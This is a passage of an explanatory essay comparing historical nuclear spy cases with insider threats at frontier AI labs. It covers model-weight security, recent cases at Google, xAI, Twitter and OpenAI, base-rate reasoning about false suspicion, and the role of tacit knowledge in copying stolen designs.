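# What nuclear spy cases teach, and do not teach, about protecting AI labs

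## Nuclear spy cases and what AI labs have to protect

Nuclear espionage is the theft of secrets about how to build nuclear weapons or how to make the material inside them. The best-known cases come from the Manhattan Project, the American-led program that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the project, including two physicists who each handed over the design of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of that design, on August 29, 1949. Later cases arose in the Netherlands and Israel and, half a century after the war, at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico.

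Governments responded with practices that still shape secret work. They compartmentalized secrets, so that each person learned only what the job required. They investigated people before granting security clearances, gave some of them polygraph tests, and searched for spies when something seemed to have leaked. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now have a similar problem. Rivals and foreign governments want what these labs have, and many of the labs' own staff must handle it every day to do their work. It is not obvious that the nuclear practices would help, since several are expensive and some have harmed innocent people.

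### Who counts as an insider

An insider is any employee, contractor or partner who has authorized access and could misuse it. The term is not an accusation, and nearly all insiders are honest. It distinguishes theft by people who already have access, which walls and passwords do little to stop.

Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, quoted in the forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, classified insiders by their access to the systems that process the company's models. "Sophisticated" insiders had access or could request it, while "basic" insiders had neither standing nor temporary access. In its report on the security standard it adopted under that policy, Anthropic said it aimed to stop basic insiders but put sophisticated insiders, and those working for a state, out of scope. That excluded the closest equivalent of Klaus Fuchs, the physicist and atomic spy whose job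 gave him the bomb design. The company has since changed its position. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its 2026 policy requires protection against insider threats and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. During training, a lab runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model on specialized chips, and software adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the file can then run the trained model with suitable software and hardware. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study from the research organization RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) call the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because they are the product of everything the lab spent on data, computing and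 ideas.

A lab cannot simply lock its model weights in a vault. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that users send requests over the internet to machines that hold the weights, and that researchers need the weights on their own research systems to train the next model. Copies therefore sit on several systems, some of which handle requests from the internet. Nevo and colleagues advise labs to gather the copies onto a few monitored systems and to reduce the number of people allowed to access them.

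At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company has also begun to set egress limits, which cap how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. These limits are meant to slow a thief down, since the weights are a very large file and would take a long time to send out. OpenAI protects its unreleased weights in a similar way, requiring approval by several people and restricting outgoing traffic, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*.

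Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and findings that make training or running models cheaper or better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for a slightly wider class and sorts them by the stage at which a lab applies them. Some improve training itself, such as a new model architecture or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after its main training, often cheaply. One well-known example, now public, uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its behavior. A third group makes a finished model faster or cheaper to run, or improves its answers. Between 2012 and 2023, such gains halved the computing that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, an almost threefold saving each year.

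Labs do not keep such secrets in one place. A training method may exist as code on a developer's laptop, a design document, a chat thread, a slide for management and something a dozen people know. The secrets also vary widely in size. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe tricks that fit into a few spoken sentences and training pipelines that run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and they find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to carry away. Part of what a good researcher knows is also tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgment that people have not put into writing and perhaps cannot, such as a sense of which experiment is worth running.

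Someone who has the weights can also work out some of the methods behind them. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) listed training datasets and hardware as other things worth taking, and named insiders as one route by which Chinese companies might get them. Toner also warned against making policy as if Chinese progress rested on theft alone, since Chinese scientists and engineers are inventive in their own right. The Soviet nuclear program likewise relied on its physicists' own inventiveness as well as on theft.

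### The nuclear cases

A bomb-maker has to obtain fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and then bring enough of it together fast enough. One such material, uranium-235, occurs mixed with the far more common uranium-238, and separating the two (enrichment) took most of the Manhattan Project's effort. Another, plutonium, is made in reactors and is easier to obtain, but it does not work in the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. It needs implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides. The amount of material required falls with the square of its density, so a core squeezed to twice its normal density needs only a quarter as much.

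| Person | Place and years | Role | Taken or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Britain and US, 1941–49 | Theoretical physicist | Implosion design, enrichment data | Confessed in 1950; nine years in prison |
| Ted Hall | Los Alamos, 1944–45 | Junior physicist | Implosion design, enrichment methods | Never prosecuted; admitted spying in the 1990s |
| David Greenglass | Los Alamos, 1944–46 | Army machinist | Sketches and a part of the bomb's trigger | Pleaded guilty; almost ten years in prison |
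| George Koval | Oak Ridge and Dayton, US, 1944–46 | Army radiation-safety technician | Details of plutonium and polonium production | Left for the Soviet Union in 1948; never tried |
| A. Q. Khan | Netherlands, 1972–75 | Metallurgist at a subcontractor | Centrifuge designs, supplier lists | Led Pakistan's enrichment work; Dutch conviction fell on appeal |
| Mordechai Vanunu | Dimona, Israel, 1976–85 | Nuclear-site technician | Photographs and an account of weapons work | **Disclosure to the press** (1986); 18 years in prison |
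| Wen Ho Lee | Los Alamos, 1990s | Weapons-code scientist | Alleged: warhead secrets for China | **Espionage never proved**; pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling files |

Two cases in the table need caveats. Vanunu took his photographs to a British newspaper and did not work for a foreign intelligence agency, although an Israeli court still convicted him of espionage and treason. Lee copied weapons files without permission, but prosecutors never showed that he gave anything to China. His case belongs in the table because labs will also have to investigate people, and some of them will be innocent of what their employer suspects.

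The table's seven rows also provide less evidence than seven independent cases would. Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Koval all spied on the Manhattan Project for the Soviet Union during the Second World War, so their cases are closer to one observation than to four. And the table includes only spies whom investigators, journalists or historians eventually identified, so it omits those who were skilled or lucky enough to escape identification.

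### Base rates and false positives

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a historical study posted on an online forum, estimates that Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 percent of the Manhattan Project's employees but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The share of spies among the people being screened is called the base rate. When it is this low, people tend to misjudge what a good test can do.

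Imagine an organization of 10,000 people, ten of them spies, and a screening test that catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly marks 5 percent of honest people. The test picks out eight of the ten spies. It also picks out about 500 of the 9,990 honest employees. Each of those 500 is a false positive, an honest person whom a test or investigation marks as a suspect. Of the 508 or so people under suspicion, fewer than 2 in 100 are spies. In general, for a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*:

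share of suspects who are spies = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Nobody knows the base rate of spies at an AI lab. The Manhattan Project figure leaves out any undiscovered spies, and the rate at a lab today might be higher or lower. But even with ten times as many spies in the example, six out of seven suspects would still be honest.

### Where the comparison came from

The forum study seems to be the earliest of three works that brought the nuclear cases into AI security, since the newest works it cites date from 2021. It argues that a handful of spies, most of them motivated by ideology, probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by two or three years. It also argues that spying on AI will matter most if progress depends on compact ideas, and less if it depends mainly on building larger models. It is the most cautious of the three works, warning that secrecy tends to perpetuate itself and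 could make dangerous AI systems harder to understand.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the comparison famous. He was a researcher at OpenAI who criticized its security in an internal memo, and OpenAI later dismissed him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay which argues that AI labs guard secrets of nuclear importance about as well as an ordinary start-up would, and that only government help could keep model weights and algorithmic secrets from a determined state. Its main historical example is about publication rather than spying. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements which suggested that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists had made a faulty measurement of their own, had nothing to check it against, and turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this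 doomed their project. The example supports publishing less, but it is little help in deciding how to handle a colleague who has chosen to reveal secrets.

The third work, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), came from the consultancy Gladstone AI. It sets out how the United States might run a secure national program to build AI that surpasses people at every task, an idea others had already called a "Manhattan Project". Its central claim is that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and former intelligence officers, but many of them are anonymous and parts of the text are blacked out, so outsiders can check little of it. The claim is best read as the informed suspicion of people whose job is to look for such threats. It also doesn't establish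 how common spies are in the labs, since one well-placed insider is enough to penetrate a lab.

### When a nuclear lesson transfers

A lesson from the nuclear spy cases applies to an AI lab if the mechanism that made it true in the nuclear case also exists at the lab, and not otherwise. A resemblance between bombs and AI models is not enough to show that the lesson applies.

One lesson of the nuclear spy cases is that a government cannot ration a scarce material if it fails to protect the ideas that make the material go further. The Western allies had cornered the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. With the poor ore left to them, the Soviets would have found it slow and costly to separate enough uranium-235 for a simple bomb, but they could breed plutonium from it, and they learned from the stolen implosion design how to make plutonium explode. AI labs also hold ideas that would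 help a thief get around a shortage. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a rival that steals an algorithmic secret for training models with less computing can do more with the chips it has. Researchers who spoke to Harris and Harris generally believed that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient.

Stolen model weights are much easier to check than stolen bomb designs were. Soviet scientists checked and rechecked what the spies sent them because they feared it might be American disinformation, and the project's leaders had reason to expect execution if the first test failed. The historian Michael Gordin, whom the forum study cites, thinks it an open question whether the stolen data saved the Soviets any time at all. But they had to do this work because nobody could test a bomb design cheaply. A thief with the right hardware can load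 stolen weights, ask the model some questions and know within the day whether the file is genuine. The lesson that a thief must redo much of the work before trusting stolen material therefore doesn't apply to weights, and it applies only partly to algorithmic secrets. The thief can try a stolen training method on a small model for very little money, but may have to pay for a full-sized training run to find out whether it still works at that scale.

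## Insider cases at AI companies so far

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public case of an employee stealing a frontier model's weights. The known cases involve documents about Google's data centers, source code from xAI (the company behind the Grok models), and talk in an OpenAI meeting room. Only the Google case has reached a verdict. An older case at Twitter did not involve AI, but it is relevant to what an AI lab might face because a foreign state recruited employees of an American technology company.

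Three of the four led to criminal charges.

| Person | Role | Taken or sought | Acts | Discovery | Arrest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah | Twitter employees | Personal details of critics of the Saudi government | From late 2014 | By October 2018 | Abouammo in November 2019 | Abouammo convicted in 2022; Alzabarah fled |
| Linwei Ding | Google software engineer | Documents on AI chips and data centers | May 2022 to April 2023 | By March 2024 | March 2024 | Convicted of theft, **cleared of espionage**; a year in prison, less a day |
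| Abdulrahman Alfozan | OpenAI engineer | Alleged: recordings of executives' meetings | About September 28, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | October 9, 2026 | **Untried**; pleaded not guilty |

Taiwanese prosecutors have also detained an Nvidia employee, according to a brief mention in The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. That investigation concerns chip smuggling, not the loss of company secrets.

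### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents from the company's network to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that link them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They were closer to A. Q. Khan's centrifuge drawings than to a bomb design, since they would help someone build the supercomputer used to make AI models rather than a model itself.

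By about June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023, while still working at Google, he was setting up his own company in China, Zhisuan, and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late that year he applied to a state talent program in Shanghai that recruits scientists working abroad, and wrote that he would help bring China's computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". In December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the documents to his own computer.

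Google detected the copying and reported it. The Nitrosworld wiki's *United States v. Linwei Ding* dates Ding's arrest to March 6, 2024, nearly two years after the first uploads.

In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven were for economic espionage, a heavier charge that also requires prosecutors to prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Ding's lawyers had argued that there was no evidence he meant to use the documents for anyone. One of them told the jury that Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

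The judge, Vince Chhabria, accepted the theft charges but doubted the espionage case. In an earlier ruling, which PYMNTS reported, he let the espionage charge go ahead, partly because of a company memo about working with public universities and local governments in China. But he called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit China "as opposed to benefiting himself through an opportunity PRC was providing". In June 2026 he refused to overturn the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

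On August 20 Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing at the trial had indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government. The timing of the evidence probably hurt the prosecution too. Chhabria had pressed prosecutors on what Ding intended when he uploaded files in spring 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. Ding's application to the talent program, the plainest sign that he was appealing to the Chinese state, came months after those uploads.

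On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and almost $190,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years. Reports differ on the fine: Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000.

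Whether the documents were meant for a Chinese company or the Chinese government makes little difference to Google, which lost control of them either way. The distinction matters more when applying lessons from the nuclear cases. Hardly anyone but governments could use a stolen bomb design, so nuclear spies nearly always supplied a state. Stolen AI technology has commercial buyers, and Ding proposed to use it in his own business. If Chhabria is right about the motive, an employer watching for loyalty to a foreign state would have been looking for the wrong motive.

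### xAI and its former engineers

Some of those commercial buyers may be other AI labs. xAI has accused two of its former engineers of taking its source code, and it has also sued OpenAI. According to Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, xAI alleges that one engineer, Li, uploaded its entire code base to a personal cloud account, and that the other, Fraiture, copied source code and internal materials to a personal device before joining OpenAI. xAI has not proved either allegation in the case Tishler describes. If they are true, the method was much like Ding's, and the most likely motive was a career move.

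Judge Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI because xAI had not connected OpenAI's own conduct to what the engineers had allegedly done. The facts in the complaint did not make it plausible that OpenAI had induced a theft, and xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received the material or built it into anything. A company is not liable for a theft merely because it hired the person accused of it. The dismissal did not decide whether the engineers took anything.

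Tishler thinks that if the suit had survived, xAI would have faced the harder problem of proving that OpenAI had used the code. In an ordinary trade-secrets case, outsiders can often see the use, as when a salesman takes a customer list to a competitor and the competitor starts calling the customers. But the code behind a frontier model runs to millions of lines, and even its developers cannot fully explain how a given ingredient affects what the model can do. Finding xAI's code on an OpenAI machine would not show that the code had improved any model.

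Courts have relied on indirect evidence before. In a 2019 case, the self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware of copying its code and starting a rival, AllRide. WeRide could not inspect AllRide's software, so its expert testified that nobody could have developed AllRide's demonstrated driving abilities within ten weeks of the employee's last day at WeRide. AllRide had also mounted its radar on the front center of the roof, as WeRide did but most competitors did not. The expert explained that WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar there. The court granted an injunction.

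Tishler suggests that an AI lab could argue in the same way from a rival's suspiciously fast progress. She acknowledges that this is difficult because AI companies release better models all the time. A sudden improvement at one of them is normal, and it is hard to tell a stolen method from one that the rival's own researchers found. The Soviet bomb of 1949, by contrast, copied a particular American design, and anyone able to compare the two could see the resemblance. A lab whose training method is stolen may never learn whether a competitor is using it.

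### Saudi recruitment at Twitter

The Twitter case is a proven example of a state recruiting insiders, which the cases of Ding and the xAI engineers are not. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, between November 2014 and May 2015 Saudi officials and a go-between persuaded two employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, to use their work credentials to look up people who had criticized the Saudi government. The officials wanted email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and IP addresses, which together could help locate a person.

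Abouammo allegedly received a luxury watch and cash. Alzabarah's motive is less clear from the charges, which refer to "money and other benefits" for both men. After returning to Saudi Arabia, Alzabarah found a job in which he continued to work on the kingdom's behalf.

Twitter's managers confronted Alzabarah about looking up users' data. He asked the go-between and others for help, left the United States the next day and resigned by email on the way. FBI agents questioned Abouammo in October 2018, when he allegedly lied to them and produced a false invoice. They arrested him in Seattle in November 2019. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent, but Alzabarah was beyond the reach of American courts.

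The Saudi officials needed only two people whose ordinary jobs gave them access to the right database, not a spy with rare technical knowledge. The Soviet Union similarly profited from an army machinist at Los Alamos as well as from physicists. At an AI lab, engineers and support staff who had no part in inventing a method may still be able to read about it. However, a few phone numbers are easy to copy and immediately useful, which is true of only some algorithmic secrets.

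### The recorder at OpenAI

The most recent case also has a Saudi connection, but its meaning is much less certain. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and legal resident of the United States since 2020, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not yet proved any of their allegations in court.

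According to the unsealed court papers, as reported in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026), Alfozan started around mid-August by asking an AI assistant inside OpenAI which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met external partners. In late September, a chatbot account linked to his wife received a series of requests for help building a small recorder. Prosecutors attribute the requests to Alfozan and have not charged his wife.

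The recorder was placed in the back of a television in the conference room on about September 28, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives discussed unpublished research and product plans in that room, and Alfozan was not authorized to attend meetings there. OpenAI staff found the device, wrapped in toilet paper, on September 30.

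The room had no camera when the recorder was put there, but cameras elsewhere in the offices had recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September. OpenAI began working with the FBI, and by October 5 the room had a hidden camera, which filmed him that day checking behind the television. Security staff also searched a bag he had left in a printer room and removed a second recording board. He later sent the company a list of what had been stolen from the bag, which included a credit card and sunglasses but not the board.

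FBI agents arrested Alfozan on October 9, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia with his family on a one-way ticket. At Twitter, managers had confronted Alzabarah, which gave him a day's warning and enough time to flee. OpenAI obtained the film by letting Alfozan carry on for more than a week after it found the device. Waiting is risky if a suspect still has access to other secrets, and it would have been a poor choice if Alfozan had been copying weights.

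It is not clear whether the recorder captured any conversations. OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of the files. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or exfiltrated model weights, source code or customer data. The statement described what the company knew in October, while the investigation was still running.

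The evidence about motive comes mainly from a memo in which prosecutors asked the court to keep Alfozan in jail. According to ABC News, they wrote that he was in frequent contact throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who told him about a new Saudi AI initiative, repeatedly tried to recruit him and asked when he would leave OpenAI. Alfozan allegedly answered that he would stay until his stock vested. A note on "Riyadh tasks", last edited in mid-September, listed finding an apartment and a job for his wife. After the arrest, a Saudi military official allegedly booked and paid for the family's flight out of the country.

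All of this is consistent with a plan to bring his next employer something valuable, but also with the situation of a man who had a baby, a job offer at home and parental leave about to start. An offer of work from a royal does not show that anyone asked him to bug a conference room, and the only charge so far, under the federal Wiretap Act, does not involve a foreign government. Prosecutors have said that more serious charges could follow.

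The court has changed its mind about how much the Saudi connection matters, at least for bail. On October 19, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear for trial and ordered him held, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover bail of any amount, which Tse thought looked like a blank check. In November Alfozan's lawyer asked again for his release, asserting in a motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to presume their investigation was complete.

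On November 24 Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day prosecutors moved to revoke the release, arguing that Alfozan's Saudi connections still gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing was set for December 3. The trial should begin in January 2027, according to *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

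The evidence that Alfozan handled the recorder is thus much stronger than the evidence about whom it was for. In Ding's case, too, the evidence was stronger on what he did than on whom he did it for. Cameras and access logs record what a person did but rarely why, and Fuchs's motives are well known largely because he confessed. A lab can withdraw a person's access for breaking its rules without knowing whom the person meant to benefit, but it should be slower to call the person a spy.

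Whatever the verdict, the choice of a microphone matters because one in the right room might pick up several of the shorter algorithmic secrets in an afternoon. Labs' controls on their weights, such as egress limits and approval by a second person, would not stop it.

### Cases that nobody has seen

Like the table of nuclear spies, the record of AI cases includes only insiders who were caught, and probably not all of them. A company that finds an employee copying files can dismiss the person quietly, and it has reasons to, including concern about how customers and investors would react. Outsiders usually hear of a theft when prosecutors bring charges or the company sues.

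Careless thieves are therefore probably overrepresented. Ding stored Google's documents on Google's own cloud. The person who hid the recorder at OpenAI left a physical object that staff could find, and the chatbot requests left a written trail. An engineer who explains a training method from memory to a new employer leaves no object or log. We can't tell from the record whether such losses are far more common than those in the table.

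Investigators also find more cases where they look harder. When the charges against Alfozan became public, the FBI's director called protecting American work on superintelligence one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Cases with a foreign connection attract federal agents and national coverage, while an engineer who takes code to a local competitor is more likely to face a civil suit or no legal action. So the prominence of Chinese and Saudi nationals in such a small set of cases cannot show how often people of any nationality steal.

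The absence of a known weight theft is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose that *k* insiders had stolen weights and that each theft had a chance *d* of becoming public by now, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no case at all would be:

(1 − *d*)^*k*

If there had been three thefts of model weights, each with a 30 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would be about 34 percent, so the absence of known cases would be unremarkable. If the chance of exposure were 80 percent, that figure would be under 1 percent, and the absence of known cases would be good evidence that there had not been three thefts. Both exposure rates are invented, and nobody outside the labs can supply the real one. Weights are large files, so moving them ought to leave more traces than a conversation does, but a lab that noticed the traces would still have to decide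 to tell the public.

The cases known so far therefore neither confirm nor refute Harris and Harris's claim about Chinese penetration of the labs. The public record of nuclear spying looked just as thin at a comparable stage. A 1948 list of publicly known Manhattan Project spies would have omitted both physicists who gave away the plutonium bomb's design.

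## Working out what a thief gains from documents, know-how and weight files

A lab cannot protect every secret equally, so it has to estimate what a thief would gain from each one. Nuclear history helps with this estimate because the Soviet Union, Britain and reportedly Pakistan all had the design of a working bomb and still needed years to build their own. If whatever delayed them also exists at an AI lab, a thief would gain less from stolen documents than it appears, and more from the people who wrote them.

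### Why a working design was not enough

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge. People can write down and copy explicit knowledge, but they have to acquire tacit knowledge by practice, as children learn to ride a bicycle. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his University of Edinburgh colleague Graham Spinardi made the case for this explanation in the mid-1990s, most fully in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

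It follows that a country with the documents, but no contact with the people who wrote them, should find building a bomb about as hard as the original builders did. Its bomb should also differ somewhat from the original, even if it wants an exact copy, because its builders must fill the gaps in the instructions with their own skills.

The physicists who planned Los Alamos expected no such difficulty. They thought the hard part was producing the fissile material, and Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because assembling a bomb would be easy. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the unforeseen work was engineering. Implosion required more precise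 high explosives than anyone had needed before, so the staff had to learn to cast them without cracks or bubbles and to set off the whole shell almost simultaneously.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that these could not replace judgment, meaning a feel for which results to trust. They thought a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25 percent of it. A new designer took about five years to become useful. One interviewee had tried and failed to put the whole craft into a classified textbook, finding it "too dynamic".

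Britain took five years to copy the American bomb, longer than the original took, although it should have had the easiest time making a copy. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles, and they helped to compile a manual from memory. In 1944 planners expected the country's whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff, but by early 1952 it had over 5,000, more than 1,000 of them working on the bomb. The team knew what the finished parts should be like but not always how to make them. For example, nobody on the team knew how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium, and the explosive charges shrank so unevenly in their molds that the engineers filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

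MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. Some of the designers wanted nuclear testing to continue, and stressing the importance of their own judgment supported their case. Most had worked on highly refined weapons with little margin for error, whereas a large, crude bomb tolerates more error. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Nearly every country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium while it worked on the design, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken.

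Pakistan's case comes closest to settling that last point. Pakistan reportedly received a Chinese design that had worked in a 1966 test. China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs, according to news reports cited in Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Pakistani engineers still took several years to master implosion, and Dennis thinks China's help hardly sped them up. An American official reportedly said that having a cookbook design "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". The reports may be wrong, but if China did supply the uranium, a shortage of material cannot explain the delay.

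Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory founded in 1952, is often cited as further proof, but inexperience may not have been the only cause of its early failures. Its staff had access to the Los Alamos documents, yet their first two bombs, which deliberately used a new core material, fizzled, and the first left its test tower standing. Missing know-how evidently slowed the foreign programs that had tested a bomb by the mid-1990s, but it didn't make them fail. All of them seem to have succeeded at the first attempt, which the theory would not predict.

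### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore's managers set up something close to a controlled test of whether a country with no access to secrets could design a credible bomb. According to documents released by the National Security Archive (2025), they gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but could read only open literature. They had to put questions to the supervising committee in writing, so that no one's facial expression would give away an answer.

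The job was supposed to take a year. The physicists admitted they could have designed a uranium gun much sooner, but they chose plutonium implosion, partly because it was the more interesting problem. They finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Their bomb was too big for a missile but small enough for an airplane or a truck. James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, later told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

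Three good physicists could design a bomb, as Oppenheimer had guessed, but these three had advantages that he lacked in 1942. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of published work on shock waves, explosives and reactors. They were also chosen for their ability to do independent research, and Frank placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

The result is strong evidence that people can design a basic bomb without an apprenticeship. It has little bearing on whether building one requires an apprenticeship, because the team built nothing. The team could assume that the imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops and a diagnostic bunker. Producing the plutonium alone would have required plants costing about $60 million, several hundred staff and $10 million a year. The physicists believed that their design needed no test, but they learned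 that they were right only when Frank told them, and a real government would have had nobody to confirm it. Frank doubted that a few stolen pages could convey the understanding needed to make a weapon.

By the 1960s, then, a good design had become fairly easy to work out, but turning one into a bomb was still slow. This limited what a thief could gain from even perfect drawings.

### What the Soviet Union did with Fuchs's material

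The Soviet Union gained nothing from the first important document it obtained for a year. In October 1941 Moscow received a secret British report that a bomb was feasible. German troops were advancing on the city, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected disinformation, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Igor Kurchatov, who would later lead the Soviet project, saw the report in late 1942 and concluded that very good physicists had written it.

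Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the spies. Instead, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas in meetings and seminars, and Soviet physicists then investigated them independently. This concealed the source, and it must also have been a good way to check the material, since people who did not know the American answer could not adjust their results to match it.

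In June 1945 Fuchs handed over a sketch of the plutonium bomb with measurements and a detailed description. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues received the documents later that year. They were already working on their own design but decided that a copy would be safer, and making it took four years. Khariton later said that Soviet scientists still had to do "all the same calculations and experiments". He had asked for 70 people at the new weapons laboratory and was questioned about why he wanted so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Casting the explosives and firing them simultaneously caused so much trouble that the project brought in senior engineers to take charge.

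Most of the Soviet project's effort lay outside the laboratory. Holloway gives an official total of more than 600,000 people for 1951. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, over 100,000 were looking for it or mining it in the Soviet Union, and over 200,000 worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in places such as the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Fuchs's documents did give the project the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once, and in particular to concentrate on plutonium first.

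Most estimates of the time saved are between six months and two years. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, said "one or two years at most" in an interview described in Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* reports that Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave a similar figure for Fuchs in 1950. *Catching Fuchs*, in History Today, mentions a more recent estimate of six months to two years. The forum study's figure of two or three years, which covers all the spies, is higher than most.

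These numbers also reflect a dispute over credit, which gave Soviet physicists some reason to choose a low figure for what spying contributed. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers said that their work had made the bomb possible, and angry scientists published secret records to show what they had done themselves. Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the dispute was partly about whether Russia was condemned to borrow or steal from the West.

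A small saving does not mean that the documents were poor. If designers and plutonium plants work side by side, the bomb has to wait for whichever takes longer:

time to first bomb = max(design time, material time)

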